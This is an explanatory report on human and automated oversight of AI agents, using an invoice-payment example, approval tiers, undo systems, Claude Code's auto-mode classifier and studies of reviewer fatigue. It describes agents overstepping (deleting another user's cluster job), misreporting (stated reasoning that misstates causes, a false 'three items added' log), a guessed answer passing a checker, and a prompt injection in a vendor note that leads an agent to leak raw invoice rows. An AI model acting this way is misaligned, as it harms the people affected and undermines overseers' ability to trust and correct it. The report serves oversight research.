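A faithful replay shows what the agent did and which inputs it had, but not why the model chose that action. Suppose the agent proposed a fraudster's account number after reading an invoice with a line about new bank details. Replaying the model's recorded replies gives the same account number every time, so the company can't learn from it whether the line caused the mistake.

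To test this, the company can rerun the model from the point just before its decision, with one input changed. *Causal Agent Replay* uses this method and first measures how often the model repeats its original action when nothing has changed. If it does so only half the time, one different answer after removing the suspicious line means little. The company might therefore run the model 50 times with the line and 50 times without it. If the fraudster's account appears 40 times with the line and never without it, the line very probably affects this model's choice. Even a clear result describes how the model runs now, so it is only indirect evidence about the original decision.

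Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can be wrong about why they acted, just like an agent's later account. Shah and Kathrotia design their records on the assumption that a model may misreport why it acted, although they don't measure how often this happens. The company can check a stated reason the same way it checks a suspicious line. If the agent wrote that it chose the account because of a letter from the supplier, the company can remove the letter and ask again. If the model still chooses the same account almost every time, the letter probably wasn't decisive.

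An agent's text can still give investigators a useful lead. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, a task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The agents never found the weather data, but one rerun produced an answer of 30%, which the automatic checker accepted as correct. The text of the answer showed that it was a guess based on general historical patterns. Someone who looked only at the score would have thought the rerun had fixed the failure.

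### Finding the step that went wrong

Long runs can contain hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail. Naming the right agent is easier than the right step, because one agent may act many times.

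The usual test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the first three methods tested on it found the step that caused the failure in 14.2% of cases. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method called Step-by-Step found the exact step in 22.3% to 27.2% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. *ReCast* (2026) reports roughly 17% to 32% for the same method, depending on the model and the group of runs. Both papers use Step-by-Step as a baseline for newer methods, so the best methods may well do better.

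High scores on these tests can also mislead. If the faulty step is the last one in 20 of 100 runs, a program that always answers "the last step" scores 20% without reading any of them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) subtracts the score of the best such guess, so a method that finds 25% of the faulty steps gets credit for only five percentage points. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on every benchmark it examined, a predictor that never checked one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1.

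People don't always agree on which step caused a failure. In Luan and colleagues' study, all three trained annotators independently chose the same step in 74% of the failures, and at least two agreed in 96%. Several steps can contribute to a failure, and choosing between them is partly a matter of judgement.

A payment is often easier to trace than a failed web search, because the same few values should pass unchanged between components. If the money for invoice 1187 had gone to the wrong account, the company could compare the account number in the supplier records, the invoice, the agent's proposal, the manager's screen, the executor's request and the bank's confirmation. The investigation should start at the first place where the number differs, and finding that place doesn't require a language model.

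## Which actions should wait for a person, and which can be undone instead?

By the time a company traces a wrong account number to its source, it has usually lost the money. Preventing the loss requires a review before payment, but no finance manager has time to review everything an agent does. The company has to choose which actions need a manager's approval, which can run because someone can reverse them later, and which an automated reviewer can handle.

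### Five tests for sorting actions

Most schemes start with whether an action can be undone and how much harm it could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) rates actions on both. Software blocks actions on a forbidden list, runs those on a low-risk list and sends the rest to a person, including any that nobody anticipated. Categories that are too coarse hold up harmless actions, while ones that are too fine take a lot of work to keep up to date.

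An action should count as reversible only if its consequences can be reversed too. A clerk can correct a supplier's account number in seconds, but that doesn't recover a payment sent to the wrong account in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a scale from 0 to 10 for the size of the harm. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

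Who bears the harm also matters. A wrong ledger entry takes the accounts department some time to fix, but a late payment hurts a supplier who never agreed to deal with an agent. In a case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

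That case also shows why clear instructions matter. "Pay invoice 1187" specifies the action and its target, but "sort out the overdue invoices" leaves the agent to choose both.

The last test is novelty. If the company has paid a supplier forty times, its records are very useful for judging the forty-first payment to the same account, but almost useless for judging the first payment to a new one. The executor can check for this by looking up whether the company has paid the account before. This is safer than the method in *A2H* (2026), where the agent asks a person when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, because a model can be very confident about a forged account number.

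*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate to a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas in Pan and Hou's risk score, low ratings on other factors can offset irreversibility. The drawback is that even a one-line thank-you email has to wait for a person, because it can't be unsent.

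### Three tiers in an accounts department

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides what agents do into three tiers. In the "autonomous" tier, the agent acts by itself, because little can go wrong and somebody can reverse it. In the "notify" tier, for medium risks, it also goes ahead, but an operator hears about it. The "approve" tier holds everything high-risk or irreversible, which needs a person's explicit consent. Here is how six actions might fall:

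| Action | What decides it | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order and draft the ledger entry | Easy to correct, and only the department is affected | Autonomous |
| Put a disputed invoice on hold | Easy to lift, but the supplier may get its money late | Notify |
| Email a supplier to confirm that its invoice has arrived | Nobody can unsend it, though little can go wrong | Approve, if the company follows the wording strictly |
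| Pay the usual 90-euro phone bill to an account the company has paid before | Small and familiar, but hard to reverse | Approve, if the company follows the wording strictly |
| Pay invoice 1187, for 4,800 euros | Large and hard to reverse | Approve |
| Change a supplier's account number | Easy to correct, but every later payment depends on it | Approve |

The third and fourth rows are awkward. The company in the running example lets the agent pay up to 1,000 euros without asking, so its treatment of the phone bill already departs from AWS's wording. That seems reasonable, because the company can afford to lose 90 euros occasionally.

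AWS recommends enforcing the tiers with software at the gateway, before the agent can act, and using an automated filter to remove clear policy violations before they reach a reviewer. It also recommends watching the length of the approval queue, because a growing queue may mean that too many actions are in the top tier.

### What a review costs

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day. Reviewing one takes a minute, which costs 60 cents at 36 euros an hour. One action in 200 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 60% of these. These numbers are invented, but a company can replace them with its own.

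Reviewing everything takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day and catches 0.6 harmful actions. The cost of each catch is:

cost of one review ÷ (share harmful × share caught) = 0.60 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6) = 200 euros

Reviewing everything is therefore worthwhile only if the average harmful action costs more than 200 euros. Now suppose that 20 of the 200 actions are payments and changes to account numbers, and that these include 80% of the harmful ones:

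| What the manager reviews | Time per day | Harmful actions caught per day | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, for one minute each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.60 | 200 euros |
| The 20 risky ones, for one minute each | 20 minutes | 0.48 | 25 euros |
| The 20 risky ones, for three minutes each | 1 hour | 0.72 | 50 euros |

The last row assumes that more careful reading raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 90%. If it does, the manager catches more errors by reviewing a tenth of the actions than by reviewing all of them. Reviewing the other 180 for a minute each would cost 900 euros per error caught, far more than a wrong draft entry is likely to cost. These figures exclude the cost of delays and of good actions she rejects by mistake, both of which strengthen the case for reviewing less.

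### How the threshold moves

The same reasoning applies to a single action. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare two expected costs. If the agent acts, the expected cost is the chance that it is wrong times the cost of the error. If it asks, the cost is one review. Asking is cheaper when the agent's chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

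This assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If she catches only some of the errors, the cost of an error has to be multiplied by the share she catches:

| Cost of an error | Ask below this chance of being right, if she catches every error | The same, if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 euros | Never ask | Never ask |
| 5 euros | 88% | 80% |
| 100 euros | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 4,800 euros | 99.99% | 99.98% |

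A company would need tens of thousands of similar payments to know whether its agent is right 99.99% of the time. It is therefore sensible to read the formula as "always ask a person" for large payments.

Whether an action should wait for a person depends partly on whether that person would take over the task or only approve it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand its work to a more reliable senior. With one decision left, the junior should hand over when its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's reliability, γ the cost of handing over and L the loss from an error. If the senior is right 95% of the time, a junior with a 97% chance of being right should keep the task, however much money is at stake, because the senior would be more likely to get it wrong. By contrast, an approver who can only refuse a payment can delay a correct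 one but can't send it to the wrong account.

Both formulas need a reliable estimate of the agent's accuracy, and a model is a poor source for it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. They compared each model's implied belief about its own accuracy with its actual accuracy, and found the model overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also differed in how cautious they were, and size didn't predict this. Some tended to act when they were barely more than 50% likely to be right, while others mostly asked even when their accuracy was very high.

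Telling a model the relative penalties for errors and questions helped most when the model also reasoned at length. When an error carried four times the penalty of a question, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty in 64.7% of cases at first and 87.1% with both changes. Training a small Qwen model to do the calculation raised its rate to nearly 100%. But every prompt included an accuracy figure from outside the model, and when the researchers removed it, the trained model made up its own figures and its rate fell to about 84%. An accounts department should therefore calculate this figure for each type of action from its records of past errors.

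The person's workload matters too. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that need missing information from one person, who answers one question at a time. They prove that no ranking based on each task alone gives the best order, because every question delays the others. They also find that an agent with other work can benefit from asking early, since the answer may arrive while it is busy. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average loss 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. The study covered requests for clarification, but approval requests also delay one another when they go to the same manager. The agent might ask about invoice 1187 in the morning and match other invoices while it waits.

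### Undoing instead of asking

A company can also reduce the cost of errors in several ways. If noticing and reversing a harmful action costs less than 200 euros on average, including unrecoverable losses, then by the earlier calculation staff shouldn't review all 200 actions in advance.

A hold period delays an action's effect. The executor could tell the manager about a payment now and send the money at 17:00 tomorrow unless she cancels. This makes AWS's notify tier more useful, because she can do little about money that has already gone. But if nobody answers, the payment goes through, whereas an approval gate would block it, so holds are dangerous over a holiday week. For emails, even a ten-minute hold may be enough to catch a wrong address.

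Card payments have a similar feature. A merchant can first authorise an amount, which reserves it on the customer's card, and later capture it, which takes the money. An agent could authorise a 600-euro charge and leave the capture to an employee. If the charge is wrong, the employee releases the reservation and the customer never pays.

Staged changes stay out of the real records until somebody accepts them. An agent might update 300 supplier addresses in a copy of the database, and an employee could then review a list of the differences instead of approving the edits one by one.

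Once an action has taken effect, the program can only compensate for it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes the classic method, the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating step C₁, C₂, … Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs Cⱼ₋₁ down to C₁. For example, if an agent reserves part of a budget, orders a printer and then fails to book the delivery, the program cancels the order and then releases the budget.

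Compensation can be incomplete, since a shop may charge a cancellation fee. A saga also compensates only when a step fails. A payment to a fraudster's account goes through without an error, so nothing triggers compensation until a person notices the fraud.

### Undo for language models

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the early case for applying these ideas to language models. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to read the code or command that would produce it. A user should therefore be able to let the model act, check the result, and then keep or undo it. When an action can't be undone, the software limits the possible damage by restricting what the model can access. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the model access to her bank account.

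To undo a call to an online service, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has none, GoEX has the model write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no guarantee and say their philosophy is to allow the model "to be wrong at most once". One mistake may be tolerable for a chat message, but not for a large payment. Databases allow a stronger guarantee, because GoEX can hold a transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements. Patil and colleagues also concede that checking the result isn't always best. Tasting a cake is a good way to judge it, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

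SagaLLM adds sagas to teams of agents, along with an outside record of completed steps and separate agents that check each plan. The record matters because a program can't compensate for a step it has lost track of. In one test, a driver reached an airport at 12:40 and a traffic alert came in at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had him leaving for the airport after the alert. Chang and Geng tested four models on four planning problems in March 2025, but they give examples rather than success rates, so the evidence that SagaLLM helps is thin.

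Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, treat each effect according to whether anyone can reverse it. Their software makes a refundable hotel booking immediately and cancels it if the trip falls through, but it holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. They tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the task around them later failed or was abandoned:

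| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas (compensate afterwards) | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't succeed by blocking everything. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows that the protection depends on somebody having labelled each tool correctly, which is a risk for anyone who sorts actions into tiers.

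Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated shop tasks. Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly, while most alternatives completed 7% or less. Returning to a checkpoint completed 53%, and the difference between that and Atomix could easily be chance. When a task includes two irreversible actions, the first may go out before the second fails, and Atomix can only report this. It also doesn't judge whether an action is a good idea, so it will release a payment to the wrong supplier if every step succeeds.

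*Cordon*, which holds back outside effects in a similar way, also checks how the steps fit together. For example, an agent might read an error log that contains a password, summarise it and post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks normal, but together they may publish the password. The researchers built 45 risky tasks of this kind. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 before the damage, noticed five afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The same team designed the tasks and the checks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Cordon would stop risks they didn't think of.

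Cordon undid local changes in about four milliseconds. Two ordinary Git commands for restoring files left a median of 73 differences. Requiring a person to approve the risky step raised average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, but a finance manager would take far longer to answer than the approver in that test.

### Effects that nobody can undo

All four systems fail once a secret is out. If an agent emails the payroll list to a supplier, the company can ask the supplier to delete it, but can't make them forget the salaries. The company can at least replace a leaked password before anyone uses it.

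Other effects are irreversible because people act on them. A supplier who receives a mistaken order may start making the goods, and a correction the next day won't recover the day's work. Even a search can disclose confidential text, since the web address the agent requests may contain it. Neither can be undone, so the company has to stop the action beforehand or never give the agent the secret.

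### An automated reviewer

If a company has to check an action beforehand, it can use another model to do it. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, replaces the person who clicks "approve". According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its project, because developers can review and reverse the edits later. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

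It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. AWS, by contrast, wants human reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, which helps them decide quickly but also lets the agent influence them.

The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter has flagged:

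| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%.

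The main argument for such a reviewer is that it can check all 200 of the accounts agent's actions without using any of the manager's time. If the March rates held there, it would catch 0.83 harmful actions a day, more than the manager catches in any row of the earlier table. It would also wrongly block 0.8 harmless actions a day, so about half of its alarms would be false. But the rates come from programming, and there is no good reason to expect them to hold for invoices. Anthropic also reports that in a later test, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid human testers did.

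After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also clear many blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a user who wants to allow a force-push has to name the branch the agent may overwrite rather than just say "you can force-push", and the permission normally covers one action.

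Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In current versions it is the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor, except for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law and for unattended automated runs. Those runs start in manual mode and block any action that would need approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. The classifier now runs on a newer model, and Anthropic has added rules, so the March error rates may be out of date. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and warns in its manual that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

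### The case for a named person

Some people want a named person to decide on every serious action, however accurate the classifier is. They are concerned with authority and responsibility more than error rates. The finance manager is allowed to release 4,800 euros because the company gave her that power, and the company can take it away. If the payment was wrong, she can explain her decision and face the consequences. A classifier can do neither, and its supplier hasn't agreed to accept responsibility for the company's invoices. Some laws also require human oversight.

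*Think Before You Act* (2026) similarly sends irreversible actions to a person, even when they appear to comply with every rule. A payment can satisfy all the company's rules and still be a bad idea, for example because the manager has heard that the supplier is about to go bankrupt.

Some auto mode users make much the same distinction. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic's customers, presumably some of the more satisfied ones. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns auto mode off when he works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro checks every code review that the agent writes for his colleagues.

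The argument is strong for large payments but weaker for small ones. A manager who clicks "approve" 200 times a day is formally responsible for decisions she hardly made. She could also use her authority once, by signing a policy that lets the agent pay known suppliers up to 1,000 euros. She would remain answerable for that policy even though software applies it to each bill.

Both camps would let routine, reversible work run without a prompt and forbid some actions outright, and neither would leave a high-stakes, irreversible change to a classifier alone. Both would send invoice 1187 to the manager. An automated check can also come before her review, as AWS recommends, so that she spends her time on the doubtful cases.

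People disagree mainly about cases like the 90-euro phone bill. If a review costs 60 cents, asking a person is worthwhile only when the chance that the bill is correct is below about 99.3%. A payment of a familiar amount to a familiar account is probably safer than that, so software can reasonably approve it, within a limit that a named person has set.

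## How well do people judge what they are asked to approve?

A company that sends invoice 1187 to the finance manager relies on her to notice if something is wrong with it. Most of the evidence on how often people notice comes from programmers, because their coding agents ask for permission many times a day.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval.

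Many users also set standing rules that let some actions skip approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

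Programmers report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so some of the quick approvals are probably deliberate.

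### What an approval rate can't show

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may be fine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer rejects nine of them, along with 21 harmless ones that look odd, and so approves 97%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random without reading them has the same approval rate, but stops only 0.3 harmful actions on average.

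An automated reviewer, which does not get tired, can have an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reports that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of them.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure inattention either. To measure inattention, someone has to show people a request known to be bad and count how many stop it.

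### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was false. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, judged the same commands:

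| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

The table also suggests that these testers would have added little protection beyond the check. The testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. However, people might read requests more carefully if they saw only the few that a filter passed on.

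The results call for caution. Anthropic sells auto mode, and it published them when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The code didn't belong to the testers, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted, whereas a finance manager who loses 4,800 euros has to explain it. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% means little without the false alarm rate.

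People working on their own projects could well do much better than 13.6%, but they seem less likely to close a gap of 800 to 6. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

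This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and six serious cases. If the system flagged 95 sessions in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval on because they were working on a live database, where any mistake is serious.

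### An old problem with automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when something fails. Later studies found that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually reliable (complacency) and may defer to automated recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves (automation bias).

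*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history and reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The participants failed despite making an effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the supplied checks. But they examined a risk that followed from the task's requirements in only 40 cases, produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because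 the balance should then be zero.

A finance manager can make the same kind of mistake by opening the PDF of invoice 1187 and checking only that it says 4,800 euros. If a fraudster sent the PDF, the amount will match anyway. She would find the problem only by comparing the account number with the company's supplier records.

### Harm that no single request reveals

Sometimes a careful reading of the request isn't enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary,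 but sending the file would break the user's instruction because it contains more than totals.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Something similar can happen with payments. If the agent splits invoice 1187 into five instalments of 960 euros, each is below its 1,000-euro limit and needs no approval. A rule against overpaying the invoice wouldn't catch them either, because they add up to the amount due. The policy check has to apply the limit to the total for the invoice.

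For files, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each one came from. It records the agent's actual tool calls and doesn't rely on the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a new file z from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the monitor applies this rule:

ancestry(z) ⊇ ancestry(x₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(xₖ)

The new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it. The monitor doesn't determine whether report.csv contains the raw rows, but treats the file as if it might. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares these origins with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" if its records are incomplete, so missing evidence doesn't count as safe.

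The monitor's display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, begins with the user's original instruction, word for word. It then shows the exact tool, file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The ledger doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is one.

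### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three simpler displays. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each display. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
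|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the original instruction and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. Approvals of harmful requests were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description. The ledger reduced them by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger's advantage over a plain log could be due to chance.

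The ledger also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with each display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how information passed through several files.

Better displays also led people to refuse more legitimate work. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, then at the rates in the table, people shown the ledger would stop about three more harmful requests than people shown the short description, but would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile for payments but not for routine emails.

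These rates probably wouldn't hold in an accounts department, where far fewer than half of all requests are harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. They cite a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, in which people readily accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate.

The monitor also works without a reviewer. In a separate test, two small language models carried out tasks that contained hidden attacks. When the software blocked everything that the monitor classed as a violation or unknown, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But when some records were missing, the monitor detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 when it had them all. Violations that the monitor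 misses won't appear in the ledger's summary, and the volunteers saw only correct summaries.

### Faster checking, more false confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In an early session, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

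The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used it for some answers and the original display for others. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

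With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. The likely cause of the rise is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked "reasonable".

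The volunteers who used the ledger didn't show this problem. Their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did among people who used the plain log. This may be because the ledger takes its facts from recorded events and gives no verdict, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. For invoice 1187, it seems safer to show the account number from the supplier records beside the one in the proposal than to show a tick next to "account verified". If the screen has a tick, ordinary software should produce it by comparing the two numbers.

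### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users tend to stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users.

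Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Users' reasons for interrupting, which were sorted by a model, give this view only modest support. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions users missed.

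Monitoring suits software because a programmer can test the result and often reverse it. It suits payments less well, since the bank may already have sent the money by the time a manager notices a mistake.

### What improves review

The evidence supports some changes to the manager's approval screen and workload better than others:

| Change | For invoice 1187 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
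| Fewer requests | She sees large payments but not draft ledger entries | Mixed |
| Exact arguments | The screen shows the full account number and amount | Fair, from one small experiment and incident reports |
| Original instruction restated | The screen quotes what the clerk asked the agent to do | Limited, because the experiment added it together with the event log |
| Checkable consequences | "This account was added yesterday", with a link to the change | Promising but uncertain |
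| Planted test cases | An occasional false invoice that the executor can't pay | Indirect |
| Time to decide | No target for approvals per hour | Weak, because slower reviewers differ in other ways |

Showing reviewers the exact arguments of an action helps only if they can tell from them what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, in 105 of which user review contributed to the problem. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" shows the exact command, but its effects depend on the script's contents. A prompt that shows an account number and an amount is much more informative.

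The case for fewer requests rests partly on the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires with every request. In the model, safety peaks when the system sends the reviewer only some of the actions, because sending more makes her approve without reading. But this result follows from assumptions about fatigue, not observations of people.

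An experiment with real people was less encouraging. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass:

| How participants gave permission | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions stopped |
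|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set their own rules: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. So people can still approve bad requests when a filter flags every one. The participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among those who decided on every action. Yan can't explain the difference, and the comparison covers only the actions that the participants' own rules sent back to them. The participants who set their own rules felt no less in control than the other groups.

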